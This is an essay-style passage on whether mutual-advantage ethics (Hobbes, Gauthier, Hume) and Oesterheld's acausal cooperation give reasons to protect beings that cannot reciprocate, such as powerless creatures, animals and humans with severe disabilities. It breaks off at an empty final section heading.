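# Beings who cannot reciprocate in mutual-advantage ethics and acausal cooperation

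## How mutual advantage and acausal cooperation each give reasons to help others

Mutual-advantage theories of morality hold that moral or just rules are those that each party gains by accepting, compared with having no agreement. The idea goes back to Thomas Hobbes in the seventeenth century, and the Canadian philosopher David Gauthier gave it its most influential modern form in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). Part of its appeal is that it gives people a reason to keep promises and tell the truth even if they don't care about one another or believe in any values beyond their own preferences. Its best-known difficulty is that it bases our obligations on what we gain, so it is unclear what we owe to those who have nothing to offer or withhold, such as an animal, a person with a severe disability, or a people too weak to resist its neighbours.

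Acausal cooperation, an idea from decision theory (the study of rational choice), means helping others because one's own choice is correlated with the choices of agents one cannot influence. In *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (2017), Caspar Oesterheld worked out what would follow if a great many such agents exist elsewhere in the universe. Like mutual-advantage ethics, the argument starts with agents who pursue their own goals and concludes that they have reasons to help strangers. It may therefore leave out the same beings, different ones, or none. To find out, one needs to know how each theory produces its reasons, and both begin with the same simple game.

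### The prisoner's dilemma and the gains from agreement

Two prisoners must each decide, without consulting the other, whether to confess. If both stay silent, they get light sentences, and if both confess, they get heavy ones. If only one confesses, the confessor gets the lightest sentence and the silent prisoner gets the heaviest. Each prisoner gets a shorter sentence by confessing, whatever the other does. So both confess, and they serve longer than if both had stayed silent.

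Gauthier's *The Incompleat Egoist* (1983), a pair of lectures that preceded his book, presents the same problem with payoffs in dollars. Two players each show one side of a coin without communicating.

| | Other player shows heads | Other player shows tails |
|---|---|---|
| **You show heads** | $2 each | you lose $3, the other gains $3 |
| **You show tails** | you gain $3, the other loses $3 | $1 each |

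Each player does better by choosing tails, whether the other chooses heads ($3 rather than $2) or tails ($1 rather than a loss of $3). Both choosing tails is a Nash equilibrium, because each choice is the best reply to the other. It is also Pareto-inferior, because another outcome would make someone better off and nobody worse off. If both chose heads, each would get a dollar more.

The same problem arises in larger groups. Gauthier adapts an example from the political theorist Russell Hardin in which ten people can each pay $5 for one unit of a public good, and each unit is worth $1 to every one of the ten. If all pay, each receives $10 of benefit for $5. But a person who expects *n* others to pay will net *n* − 4 dollars by paying and *n* dollars by not paying. Not paying is better by $4 whatever *n* is, so nobody pays. Pollution, overgrazed commons and taxation all have this structure,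 so even a wise government has to enforce the payment of taxes.

The non-agreement point is what each party gets without an agreement, which in the coin game is $1 per player. The cooperative surplus is what the parties produce together beyond that, which is $2 in all. People can create a surplus just by trading goods they already have. In a story from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, Bill owns a blue cap but prefers red, and Rose owns a red cap but prefers blue. Each would most like to have both caps, so each is tempted to keep one and take the other. If they swap, both are better off, even though there are still only two caps.

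Unlike the coin game, which has only one sensible bargain, most real situations have many, and people will disagree about which to choose. Gauthier therefore treats the choice of moral principles as a bargaining problem. A principle is acceptable only if every person expects to do better under it than under general egoism. The bargain is imaginary, and its parties are ideally rational, so skill at haggling makes no difference. They know their own talents and interests, but they may bargain only with their natural assets, not with the advantages that an existing society has given them. Gauthier also requires that nobody start the bargain better off from having made others worse off, a condition that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractarianism* traces to John Locke.

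Gauthier proposed dividing the surplus by "minimax relative concession". A party's relative concession is the fraction of their greatest possible gain that they give up, and the bargainers choose the outcome that makes the largest such fraction as small as possible. Suppose two people can split $100 in any way they like. Each could gain at most $100, so in an even split each concedes one half, and any other split makes one of them concede more. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Gauthier stopped treating the division as a bargain in 2013 and instead maximized the smallest proportionate gain, which also gives each person $50 in this example. Both rules divide a surplus among a given group of people, but neither determines who belongs in the group.

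### Why a rational agent would keep the agreement

In the coin game, two players who have agreed to show heads will each still earn a dollar more by showing tails. Hobbes gave this argument to a character he called the Foole, who sees the point of making covenants but not of keeping them. Gauthier replies by comparing dispositions instead of single acts. A straightforward maximizer always does what serves him best, given what he expects others to do. A constrained maximizer follows a fair joint plan, even when breaking it would serve her better, if she expects the others to do their part. If she expects them to cheat, she does what serves her best.

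Suppose people can tell reasonably well which disposition another person has. Two constrained maximizers will recognize each other, show heads and earn $2 each. A straightforward maximizer cannot exploit a constrained maximizer, because she sees what he will do and shows tails, so both earn $1. Although he makes the most of every opportunity, he gets worse opportunities than she does. Gauthier concludes that someone who wants only to do well for herself, and who can choose her disposition, should become a constrained maximizer. He calls that choice "the egoist's last act as an egoist". The argument does not depend on reputation, so it would hold even for someone who knew she would face such a conflict only once in her life.

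Whether constraint pays depends on how well people recognize each other's dispositions. If constrained maximizers identify each other nine times in ten, both show tails when they fail, and they wrongly trust a straightforward maximizer one time in ten, then a constrained maximizer earns an average of $1.90 with her own kind and $0.60 with the other kind. A straightforward maximizer earns an average of $1.20 from constrained partners and $1 from his own kind. Constraint then pays only if more than about 36 percent of the population practise it. If wrongful trust falls to one time in twenty, 20 percent is enough. Gauthier grants that whether the disposition pays in practice is an empirical question of this kind. He adds that would-be cooperators have every reason to get better at reading others and at making themselves readable.

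One objection is that people could do better by only pretending to be cooperative. Gauthier answers that pretence may fail, or may be more of a strain than it is worth, so real honesty can be the best policy. This seems right, but it makes the case for morality depend on people being poor liars. *Two Gauthiers?* (MacIntosh 1989) raises a deeper objection. Suppose one player moves first, keeps the bargain, and is seen to have kept it. The second player's cooperative disposition has now secured the first player's cooperation. If it was rational to acquire the disposition because doing so was advantageous, it seems equally rational to drop it now that dropping it is advantageous.

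MacIntosh sees two ways out, each with a drawback. If the disposition is a fixed mechanism, like a compulsion induced by hypnosis, the second player keeps her word, but it is hard to call her act free or rational at that moment. If instead she has come to prefer cooperating with people who share that preference, she acts freely and rationally, but nothing constrains her, because she is doing what she most wants. MacIntosh favours the second reading. In later essays, according to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Rational Deliberation*, Gauthier held the more radical view that the orthodox theory of rational choice is mistaken and that the Pareto-optimal choice in the dilemma is the rational one.

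All of these readings give a reason to cooperate only with partners who can cooperate in return, so the choice among them makes little difference to who is left out. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, parties to the contract must be able to contribute to what society produces, or at least to threaten its stability, since otherwise the others gain nothing by including them. A being might therefore be included either because others hope to gain from it or because they fear what it might do. Critics have long objected that this excludes many people and all animals, who can neither contribute nor threaten, an implication that Gauthier acknowledged.

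Other contract theorists avoid this implication, or part of it, by building impartiality into the agreement. John Rawls had the parties choose principles of justice from behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing their own talents or place in society. Each party could turn out to be anyone, so each has a selfish reason to provide for everyone. Gauthier points out that this leaves nothing to bargain over, because one representative person could make the choice for all. T. M. Scanlon, who used no veil, held that an act is wrong if any set of principles that no one could reasonably reject would forbid it. He thought people care about this because they want to be able to justify themselves to one another, a wish that is merely strategic in a mutual-advantage theory. Both Rawls and Scanlon are contractualists in the broad sense, and contractualism begins from the equal moral status of persons,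 as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism* explains. A person's claim therefore does not depend on the person's bargaining power. This requires a moral assumption at the outset, which Gauthier hoped to avoid. And because contractualism bases moral status on the capacity for rational agency, beings without that capacity remain a problem for it too.

### Playing against a copy of oneself

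MacIntosh states that the standard dilemma assumes each person's choice is logically and causally independent of the other's. Acausal cooperation becomes possible when the choices are not logically independent.

Suppose the other player in the coin game is an exact copy of you, in an identical room, with a mind that works deterministically. No signal passes between the rooms. Causal decision theory is the view that one should choose the act with the best causal effects. Someone who holds it will reason that they cannot affect the copy's choice, and that tails earns more whatever the copy does. The copy reasons the same way, so both show tails and each earns $1. Evidential decision theory is the view that one should choose the act that would be the best news about the world. Showing heads would be evidence that the copy shows heads too and that you earn $2, while showing tails would be evidence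 that you earn $1. So the evidential decision theorist shows heads, and so does the copy.

Heads can be the better choice even if the other player is not a perfect copy. Let *r* be the probability that the other player shows whatever you show. The expected value of heads is then 2*r* − 3(1 − *r*) dollars, and that of tails is *r* + 3(1 − *r*). Heads is worth more when *r* is above 6/7, or about 86 percent. This threshold is high because a player who shows heads loses three dollars if the other shows tails. In games where that loss is smaller, a weaker correlation is enough. A correlated choice here means a choice by one agent that is evidence of how another, similar agent chooses.

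Philosophers know this disagreement best from Newcomb's problem. You can take or leave a thousand dollars in plain view, and you receive a million if and only if a reliable process has predicted that you will leave the thousand. Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, observed that the best predictive process would be a replica of the chooser in a replica of the situation. In the prisoner's dilemma, a fellow prisoner who thinks as you do is such a replica. Leslie (1991) imagined a universe whose two halves contain exact doubles, so that if you throw a stone in your half, your double throws one in the other. Leslie called this "quasi-causing" the double's throw, and thought it as good as real causation for getting things done. He also complained that Lewis had not accepted the implications of his own points.

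In a survey of philosophers that Oesterheld cites, about 30 percent would take the thousand in Newcomb's problem, as causal decision theorists advise, and about 20 percent would leave it. Specialists in decision theory leaned further toward taking it. Oesterheld finds the case against causal decision theory much stronger than the case for it, and notes that the argument for acausal cooperation works under most rival theories, not only evidential decision theory. But the argument still rests on a contested premise, and it gives little or no reason to help anyone to a person who is sure that only the effects of a choice matter.

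### Hofstadter's donation game

In *Dilemmas for Superrational Thinkers, Leading Up to a Luring Lottery* (1983), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter extended the idea behind two-player games with a copy to a group of separate people, and coined the word "superrationality" for it. In the version that Oesterheld uses, Hofstadter sends the same letter to 20 people, who are not allowed to communicate. Each must answer C or D. An answer of C gives every other player $2, and an answer of D gives the player who sends it $5. Hofstadter explains in the letter that he picked the players because they think alike about odd problems of this kind, and each of them cares only about his or her own bank balance.

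If *k* of the other 19 send C, a player who also sends C receives 2*k* dollars, and a player who sends D receives 2*k* + 5. By causal reasoning, D is better by $5 in every case. If all 20 reason this way, each gets $5. If all 20 send C, each gets 19 × $2, or $38. A lone defector would get $43, and a lone cooperator would get nothing.

A player who treats their own choice as evidence of what the others will choose instead compares how many other cooperators to expect if they send C and if they send D. C is better if the difference is more than two and a half. Spread over the 19 other players, this means each must be about 13 percentage points more likely to send C if the player does. That is a modest requirement for people selected for thinking alike. The player doesn't need to be certain that everyone will make the same choice, and the required difference per person shrinks as the number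 of players grows.

Hofstadter argued from common rationality. Schoolchildren dividing 507 by 13, he wrote, work out the answer rather than choose it, and they all get the same one. Likewise, if the letter has a rational answer, a player who reasons their way to it also learns what the other rational players will answer. Oesterheld prefers to argue from similarity, because outside a thought experiment no authority certifies that everyone is rational. He also admits that correlations are seldom so strong in practice, and that if he received such a letter, he would not think his answer settled what the others would answer.

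Oesterheld illustrates another weakness in the argument with a story about a postal worker. You are on your way to post a C when a clerk with an excellent record of prediction tells you that 18 of the other 19 players are going to defect. Your choice now tells you hardly anything more about what they will do, so D looks right again. The clerk has told everyone much the same, so nearly everyone defects. Defection would also have been the better answer if you had learned that all the others had cooperated. Gauthier's constrained maximizer would keep her side of a bargain after seeing that the other side had kept theirs, but a plain evidential reasoner would not. To fix this, Oesterheld favours updateless choice, which means following the policy that looked best before you learned your own position, even after you learn it. A player who had settled on C before the clerk spoke would have had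 reason to expect the clerk to predict more cooperation.

### From one game to a large universe

Oesterheld does not expect superrationality to matter much among humans on Earth, because we usually have plenty of other evidence about what people will do. We have met them, know their habits, or can ask. He expects it to matter when combined with the premise that the universe is vast and mostly beyond our reach. This would be so if the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics is true, or if ordinary space extends far enough. Such a universe probably contains other intelligent beings, some of whom think about problems like this one much as we do. We cannot observe them, so no other evidence outweighs the evidence our own choice gives us about theirs, and we cannot affect them, so ordinary trade is impossible.

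Oesterheld gives the example of someone who cares only about reducing suffering and lives where little of it remains. She can reduce it slightly further, which is worth 1 unit to her and to everyone with her values, or she can help build a happy society with art, science and exploration, which is worth 100 units to distant agents who care about such things. Elsewhere lives an agent who cares mainly about art and interesting things. Her world is already about as interesting as it can be, but it also contains a great deal of misery that she could relieve while giving up little. If the two think alike, the first one's decision to build the happy society is evidence that the second will relieve the misery, so each can expect to gain much more than she gives up.

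The first woman's choice is also evidence about distant agents who share her values, and if they also build happy societies, her cause loses their work. Suppose there are equally many agents on each side, all facing the same choice between 1 and 100. If she cooperates, the probability of cooperation rises by *a* for each agent who shares her values and by *b* for each agent with the other values. Her cause then loses an expected *a* for each agent who shares her values and gains an expected 100*b* for each agent who doesn't. With very many agents, the one unit she gives up herself is negligible, so cooperating benefits her cause if *b* is more than a hundredth of *a*. The correlations can therefore be weak, as long as her correlation with agents who hold the other values is not far weaker than her correlation with agents who share hers.

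Nobody can negotiate terms with a partner beyond the visible universe, so each agent has to work out alone what a good bargain would have been. Oesterheld argues that all participants, meaning the agents who take part in acausal cooperation and whose values the others therefore take into account, should maximize one and the same quantity. It is the compromise utility function, a weighted sum of the participants' own utility functions:

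*U* = *w*₁*u*₁ + *w*₂*u*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*u*ₙ

Each *u* measures how good an outcome is by one participant's values, and each *w* is the weight that participant receives. Every participant would maximize the sum *U* where it lives. With equal weights, the suffering reducer would give up her 1 for the others' 100, and the art lover would do the same in reverse. The sum has to be the same for all because otherwise some participants would give up a lot for gains that others could have produced by giving up little. Oesterheld acknowledges that comparing one agent's units with another's is difficult. How to set the weights and what distant agents value are separate questions. Oesterheld hopes that studying how evolution and culture shape values will provide weak evidence about what distant agents value.

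Unlike mutual advantage, acausal cooperation does not require participants to be able to repay those who help them. Oesterheld argues that we should help participants who can do nothing for us, because our choice may be correlated with the choices of others who can help us but whom we cannot help.

### Taking part and being cared about

A being may fail to reciprocate for different reasons. It may lack the power to resist or punish. It may be unable to reason about agreements, like a dog or an infant. It may reason well but have no means of adding to what others produce. Or it may reason so differently from us that its choices and ours are no evidence of each other. In ordinary life these limitations often occur together, and people debating mutual advantage have rarely had to separate them. We do have to separate them when we consider acausal cooperation, because a being that reasons as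 we do seems a natural participant even if it is powerless, and a powerful being may not be a participant at all if its reasoning has nothing in common with ours.

A being can also count in two ways. It can be a participant, with its own term in the sum, or it can have no term but matter to participants who care how it fares. Dogs are not participants in donation games, for example, but if many participants dislike the suffering of dogs, that dislike is part of their utility functions and so enters the sum. Gauthier mostly rules out this second way. He gives his bargainers "non-tuistic" preferences, which leave out concern for the other parties, because he wanted a morality that would bind people who have no such concern. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a further reason for caution from the philosopher Susan Dimock: others may exploit people who let their sympathies influence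 how they bargain, as many societies train women to do.

Even when the second route is available, it may not provide what defenders of animals or of people with severe disabilities want. They usually want these beings to have direct standing, which means being owed something for their own sake rather than being protected because someone else cares about them. A dog that is safe only while enough participants are fond of dogs does not obviously have direct standing.

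## Hume's case: rational creatures too weak to resist

A being can reason as well as we do and still be too weak to resist us. In *Leviathan*, Hobbes (1651) denies that any human being is in that position, and his case for peace depends on this claim. He grants that some people are stronger or quicker than others, but he thinks these differences matter little because even the weakest person can kill the strongest, by stealth or by joining with others who face the same danger. He thinks people are even more equal in mental ability, since prudence is only experience, which everyone gains equally in equal time.

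Hobbes derives first war and then peace from this equality. People of similar ability have similar hopes of getting what they want, so two people who want the same thing become enemies. Anyone who plants a field or builds a house can expect others to band together and take it, and the invaders then face the same danger. The safest course is to strike first, which leads to the war of every man against every man. Nobody can win this war for good, since even the strongest man is vulnerable when he sleeps. The fear of death and the wish for a comfortable life therefore incline people to peace, and they can use reason to find terms on which they can agree.

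Hobbes also describes what would follow if the premise were false. In chapter 31, on God's authority, he writes that everyone by nature had a right to rule everyone else, and that people gave it up because nobody could enforce it. A man of irresistible power would have had no reason to give it up, and could have ruled the rest at his own discretion. Hobbes concludes that God's right to afflict people, as he afflicted Job, comes from his power and not from their sins. Hobbes applies this reasoning only to God, but it applies to any party that the others cannot resist.

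### Gentle usage without justice

A century later, the Scottish philosopher David Hume imagined a whole species in the position of Job. In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), he argues that justice, by which he means chiefly the rules of property and promises, exists only because it is useful. He imagines circumstances in which the rules would be useless and asks whether they would still bind. If nature supplied everything in abundance, nobody would need property. After a shipwreck, nobody blames a survivor for seizing whatever will keep him afloat. A decent man who ends up among ruffians may arm himself with any sword he can reach, whoever owns it.

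Hume then supposes that rational creatures lived among us who were so much weaker, in body and mind, that they could never resist us or make us feel their resentment, however badly we provoked them. He thinks "the laws of humanity" would bind us to give them "gentle usage", but we would be under no restraint of justice. They could hold no rights or property against us. They would have to hand over whatever we wanted, and only our compassion would limit what we did. Using such power would never cause us any inconvenience, so rules against using it would serve no purpose. Zagorac, in *Hume's Humanity and the Protection of the Vulnerable*, calls the missing condition "the rough equality of power" and describes Hume's paragraph as controversial.

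The difference between humanity and justice matters in practice. If I owe my neighbour only gentle usage, I must not torment him, and perhaps I must feed him when he is hungry, but I may move into his house. He cannot accuse me of theft, because he has no property rights against me. Hume regards humanity as a real obligation, but it rests on fellow feeling, which Gauthier's bargainers disregard. Under Gauthier's theory, Hume's creatures would therefore lose the protection of humanity as well as that of justice, unless something outside the theory supplied it.

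Hume then discusses three real groups. He says animals are plainly in the position of his imaginary creatures, and leaves it to others to decide how far they reason. He says Europeans' superiority over the native peoples of the Americas "tempted us to imagine" that these peoples were in this position too, and that Europeans then threw off the restraints of justice and even of humanity. He adds that men in many nations have reduced women to a similar slavery. He thinks men acting together are strong enough everywhere to keep up this "severe tyranny", but that women commonly break up the alliance by charm and skill in dealing with men, and so share the rights of society.

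Readers disagree about whether Hume approves of the exclusion. Peter Vanderschraaf, who defends a mutual-advantage theory, takes Hume to admit a conflict with the common conviction that we owe the vulnerable something as a matter of justice. Sugden (2019), in *Hume's theory of justice and Vanderschraaf's Vulnerablity Objection*, replies that Hume was explaining how feelings of justice arise, and that obligations of humanity can be as strict as those of justice. Hume's choice of words gives Sugden some support. He calls men's rule over women a tyranny and says that the colonists had only imagined their position, which he probably wouldn't do if he thought that strength settled every question.

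But as Sugden acknowledges, Hume never explains why the colonists' conduct was unjust as well as cruel. The explanation that best fits his theory is that they overrated their superiority. If so, better weapons would have removed the injustice. His account of women has the same weakness, since they gain their rights by finding another kind of power. He also describes how justice spreads from one family to several, and then between whole societies, as people find more to gain from dealing with one another. But his powerless creatures already live among us and still have no means of making their consent worth having. Even if Hume was only describing how justice arises, we still need to know whether the strong have any reason to extend it to such creatures.

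### When coercion pays

Suppose a strong party can obtain a servant's labour by agreement or by force. Under an agreement, the servant works willingly and produces 10, which the two split evenly. Under coercion, the servant produces only 8, and the strong party takes all of it but loses *e* to guards, locks and the risk of revolt.

| | Strong party gets | Servant gets |
|---|---|---|
| **Agreement** | 5 | 5 |
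| **Coercion** | 8 − *e* | 0 |

The strong party prefers the agreement only if 5 is more than 8 − *e*, that is, if *e* exceeds 3. Hobbes in effect assumes that *e* is always large, because anyone we enslave may kill us in the night. Against creatures who cannot resist, *e* is close to zero, so the strong party gets nearly 8 from coercion instead of 5 from agreement, even though the two together would produce more by agreeing.

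Servants who can resist a little, so that holding them down lowers the masters' payoff by 1 or 2, still do not get the agreement. This makes the example closer to real life than Hume's imaginary species suggests, since slaveholding societies maintained guards and endured occasional revolts for centuries.

A servant may also have a power that Hume does not mention, the ability to withhold good work. If the work needs care or ingenuity that nobody can extract by force, coerced output might fall to 4. The strong party would then prefer the agreement even if enforcement cost nothing, so the servant would be protected without being able to fight. Hume's creatures lack this power too, because he supposes absolute command on our side and servile obedience on theirs.

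The strong might also worry that the balance of power will change. Suppose enforcement takes no effort, and there is a probability *p* that the two sides will later swap places, with the new masters treating the old ones as they were treated. For simplicity, only the later period counts. Coercion is then worth 8(1 − *p*) to the party that is strong now, and agreement is worth 5 either way, so agreement is better if *p* is above 3/8. That is a high probability, and for a species "incapable of all resistance" it is presumably near zero. A mutual-advantage theorist therefore needs a reason for restraint that does not depend on enforcement being difficult. An acausal reason to spare the weak, if there is one, would meet this requirement. Gauthier looked for a reason of this kind in the conditions of a rational bargain.

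### The masters, the slaves and the proviso

In the example, the two parties have something to bargain over even if the servant poses no threat to the strong party. If *e* is 1, coercion gives the strong party 7 and the servant nothing, while willing work would produce 10. Sharing the extra 3 equally would give them 8.5 and 1.5, leaving both better off than under coercion. Gauthier's bargaining rule recommends this split if coercion is the non-agreement point.

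In *Morals by Agreement*, Gauthier uses a parable of masters and slaves to explain why he rejects it. The masters live off their slaves but have to pay for the force that keeps them working. One master sees that everyone would gain from an agreement in which the masters give up force, the slaves keep serving voluntarily, and both sides share the savings. But once the force is gone, the former slaves have no reason to keep serving on those terms, which they accepted only to escape coercion.

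Gauthier concludes that rational people will comply willingly with a bargain only if its starting point is free of coercion. To rule out coercion, he adopts a Lockean condition from Robert Nozick, which he calls the proviso. As quoted in *Right constraints?* (Lehning 1990), the proviso forbids worsening another person's situation "except to avoid worsening one's own through interaction with that person". I have made you worse off if your situation is worse than you could have expected in my absence. Each person thus starts with a right to their own body and powers, and can claim full compensation for losses that other people's actions cause them.

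Suppose the strong party and the servant would each have had 2 if they had never met. Coercion raises the strong party to 7 by pushing the servant down to 0, so the proviso rules out that outcome as a starting point for bargaining. If they start from 2 each instead, they have another 6 to share, and each ends up with 5. With the proviso, Gauthier's theory therefore recommends the even split in the example. A freed servant would reject the offer of 1.5 because it would leave them worse off than living alone.

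However, the strong party need not let the servant walk away. If the servant leaves, the strong party can use force again and get 7, more than the 5 from a fair agreement. The parable shows that an unfair bargain will not last once the masters have given up force, but not that masters who can easily use force should give it up. The fair agreement gives the strong party more than force does only when *e* exceeds 3, and servants who are that hard to hold down would be worth bargaining with even without the proviso.

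Gauthier also thinks rational people will be disposed to comply only with bargains that are close to fair, since anyone known to accept worse terms invites others to offer them. This makes sense when the other side loses something by a refusal, but we lose nothing when one of Hume's creatures refuses, because we can override it. Gauthier further argues that cooperation without the proviso tends to be unstable and to depend on ideology, entrenched history or differences in technology, all of which undermine the equal rationality of the parties. But Hume asks us to imagine a lasting difference in strength or technology, so this argument does not remove the problem.

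Gauthier does not extend the proviso to everyone. In a passage quoted by Lehning, he says that nobody may have acquired their starting endowment by taking advantage of other people, then corrects this to "any other co-operator". He also argues for the proviso from the standpoint of an ideal chooser who does not know which person she is. Rawls's parties would protect the weak, but Gauthier's chooser supposes that mutual benefit is possible. If the strong can do at least as well without someone's consent as they can by cooperating with that person, neither argument gives them a reason to observe the proviso. Gauthier accepts this early in the book, where he writes that among unequals one party may benefit most by coercing the other, and on his theory would have no reason to refrain.

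If the strong did observe the proviso toward everyone, Hume's creatures would gain a great deal. The strong would not be allowed to enslave them or seize the food they had gathered, because either act would leave the creatures worse off than if the strong had been absent. The creatures would still have no claim to help in a famine the strong had not caused, since Gauthier distinguishes worsening someone's situation from failing to better it.

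Lehning objects instead that Gauthier assumes these rights, when a theory of morals by agreement ought to derive them from an agreement. He proposes that the parties first agree on the starting position and then bargain over the surplus. That would make the theory more consistent, but it could easily harm the weak. Unless something hid the parties' strength from them, the strong would bargain over the creatures' rights when they could already take everything.

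### Barry's objection from power

The British political philosopher Brian Barry thought this kind of result was enough to refute justice as mutual advantage. According to Lister's *Justice and Reciprocity* (2010), his main reason was that when power is very unequal, the strong can dominate the weak instead of cooperating with them. Rules that must benefit both sides can then be deeply unjust. The agreement that gave the servant 1.5 and the strong party 8.5 is an example, since both did better under it than under coercion. People appeal to justice largely to restrain those who could otherwise do as they like, but a mutual-advantage theory restrains people less the more powerful they are.

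A defender of the theory can reply that it was never meant to cover all of morality. Gauthier (1979), in *Bargaining Our Way Into Morality*, imagines taking the largest piece of cake and hearing someone complain that this isn't fair. He answers "Of course not", because he wasn't trying to be fair. If all he wants is cake, the complaint gives him no reason to choose differently. Gauthier therefore separates the constraints that people can justify by appeal to their own preferences, which he identifies with distributive justice, from all the others, which he leaves to "speculative enquiry". He can agree that enslaving Hume's creatures would be dreadful, but he denies that anyone has shown it to be irrational for a person who does not care about them.

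This reply answers the charge that mutual-advantage theorists must approve of domination. It also raises a fair question for Barry, whose alternative, justice as impartiality, restrains only those strong people who already want to act impartially. But theorists who make this reply give up the claim to have explained justice as most people understand it. Even if two slaves did the same work and suffered equally, one who could be held down at no cost would, by this account, suffer no injustice, while one who cost 4 to guard would have a claim to half the product.

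Cohen (2016), in *Contractarianism and Moral Standing Inegalitarianism*, argues that contractarianism is more inclusive than either its critics or Gauthier supposed, and that it can justify equal moral standing for human persons in some respects. An argument from advantage would cover Hume's creatures only if the strong wanted something they could not get without restraint. As Hume describes them, the creatures have nothing of this kind to offer or withhold, so it would have to come from someone else who cares about them.

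Another response is to change the motive. Lister describes a proposal by the philosopher Allan Gibbard, who thought that Barry had overlooked a position between egoism and strict impartiality. People might be committed on principle to treating well those who treat them well, even when exploitation would benefit them more. Gibbard found this idea in Rawls. It would help Hume's creatures, who are weak but can still provide benefits. The servant who produces 10 by willing work has treated the other party well, and would receive a fair return whatever the value of *e*. But the proposal requires the strong to already have a moral commitment, which Gauthier had hoped to do without. Barry replied that people with this motive still only return benefits they receive, so anyone who cannot provide benefits is still left out.

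## Animals in a morality based on agreement

Unlike Hume's imaginary creatures, most animals could not keep an agreement if the strong offered them one, and some of these animals are far from weak. A tiger can kill a person, but we cannot make peace with it by promising to leave it alone, because it cannot promise anything in return and will not hunt less because we have kept our word. Its strength gives people who live nearby a reason to build fences and carry guns, but not to bargain. Hobbes gave a similar reason for thinking that covenants with animals were impossible. They do not understand our speech, he wrote, so they can neither accept a right from us nor transfer one to us.

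In *Morals by Agreement* (p. 268), Gauthier accepts that animals, the unborn and people born with severe disabilities "fall beyond the pale of a morality tied to mutuality". This exclusion follows from his premise that people have reason to accept only those constraints that benefit them. A person benefits from restraining herself towards another being only if that being restrains itself in return or contributes something it would otherwise withhold. Most animals cannot do either, and people can usually take the meat, milk or labour they want by force. A rule that protected animals for their own sake would restrict the bargainers without benefiting them, so they would not adopt it.

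Eggers points out in *A challenge to contractarianism* that modern contractarians such as Gauthier have a purely hypothetical agreement in mind. Since humans have not expressly consented to it either, animals' inability to do so cannot be what excludes them.

Working dogs are a harder case because a dog may work hard if its owner treats it well, and work badly or bite if he beats it. Cohen (2008), in *Contractarianism and Interspecies Welfare Conflicts*, mentions an argument by Tucker and MacDonald that many animals can agree to mutual restraint, but he sees little convincing evidence for it. Even if a dog could agree, it would be no better placed than a servant who can withhold good work. Its owner would have reason to be kind only as long as kindness got better results than beating. A hen would lack even that protection because it cannot decide to stop laying.

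### Why Carruthers gives standing only to rational agents

In *The Animals Issue* (1992), the philosopher Peter Carruthers argues that animals do no better under Rawls's and Scanlon's theories than under Gauthier's, even though Rawls and Scanlon built impartiality into their agreements. In a later essay with the same title, he assumes that most animals have beliefs and desires and feel conscious pain, but says they lack rational agency. By this he means the ability to govern one's behaviour by universal rules, such as "Don't tell lies", and to think about what would happen if a whole community adopted a rule. On his view, Martians with this ability would have full moral standing, and so would any animal that turned out to have it.

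In the book's fifth chapter, *Contractualism and Animals*, Carruthers begins with Rawls's self-interested parties, who know that they are rational agents but don't know their own talents or social position. They therefore have reason to protect every rational agent, but no similar reason to protect anything else.

The parties to Scanlon's agreement know who they are, and many of them love animals. Carruthers still thinks they could not reasonably reject a rule that gave animals no weight, because other people care just as deeply about how their neighbours dress, make love or worship. If a strong concern were enough to veto a rule, somebody could veto every rule, and the parties would never reach the agreement they all want. A person can reasonably reject a rule that ignores her own interests altogether or lets others interfere with her life as they please. A pig lacks this protection because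 it cannot reject a rule, even one that ignores its interests.

Some of the parties might instead speak for animals, as a lawyer might represent a dog in a dispute over its owner's will. Carruthers objects that these representatives would insist on equal rights to life and to freedom from suffering, which is more than most people think animals are due. He adds that plants, mountains and old buildings could then have representatives too. Neither objection is decisive, because some people do believe in equality for animals, and a mountain has no welfare for a representative to protect.

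Carruthers's main objection is that appointing representatives would be arbitrary. Contractualists like him want to explain morality as what rational agents would agree on without relying on moral beliefs. Agents who set such beliefs aside have no reason to appoint anyone to speak for animals. If they do it because they already think that animals matter, morality becomes whatever people with that moral belief would agree on, which is circular. Anyone who wants to derive morality from something non-moral, as Gauthier also does, has to take this objection seriously.

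### How Carruthers includes all human beings

The same reasoning threatens to exclude infants, people with severe intellectual disabilities and people with advanced dementia, none of whom are rational agents in Carruthers's sense. He rejects two ways of including them. The first is Rawls's, in which the parties choose on behalf of family lines and so protect everyone descended from rational agents. But in Scanlon's version, people who know they will never have children could reject a rule that protected other people's children. The second is for the parties to protect people with dementia in case they develop it themselves. Carruthers replies that some people would rather die quickly than live with dementia, and he doubts that the patient would still be the person who made the agreement.

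Carruthers relies instead on two predictions about a society in which only rational agents had rights. The first is that people would abuse the rule. No sharp line separates an infant from an adult, or a slow thinker from someone with a severide disability. Once people were used to denying rights to some human beings, the unscrupulous could deny them to anyone they called deviant or inferior. The parties could grant rights in proportion to rationality, but he thinks most people are not theoretical enough to apply such a rule safely. He sees no similar danger in excluding animals, because everyone can see the line between humans and other animals.

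He also expects that people could not live with the rule. They care about their children and ageing parents as intensely as about anything, and would not be satisfied if others respected these relatives only as property. Suppose your Mercedes blocks the entrance to a mine in which I am trapped, and I would have to wait five days for you to move it. I may destroy the car to get out, even if my life is not in danger, and you would probably agree that this was reasonable. No parent would accept the same reasoning about their child. In the later essay, Carruthers imagines a state that harvests the organs of senile people and compensates their relatives, and he predicts violent resistance. Parties who want a stable society would foresee this and give every human being basic rights.

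Many societies have allowed infanticide and remained stable. Carruthers answers that custom and religion kept them stable, and that people who now expect to discuss moral rules openly cannot rely on either. He adds that almost all of these societies were close to starvation, so parents who let a newborn die may have been saving their older children rather than denying that the baby had rights. He also argues that failing to keep someone alive may be ungenerous but need not violate that person's rights, and a baby cannot survive without help. But families in ancient Greece and Rome abandoned unwanted infants even when they were not starving. Carruthers could still say that these parents were ungenerous and violated no right, but then the rights he gives infants would not protect them from being left to die by parents who could easily have fed them.

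### The indirect protection that remains

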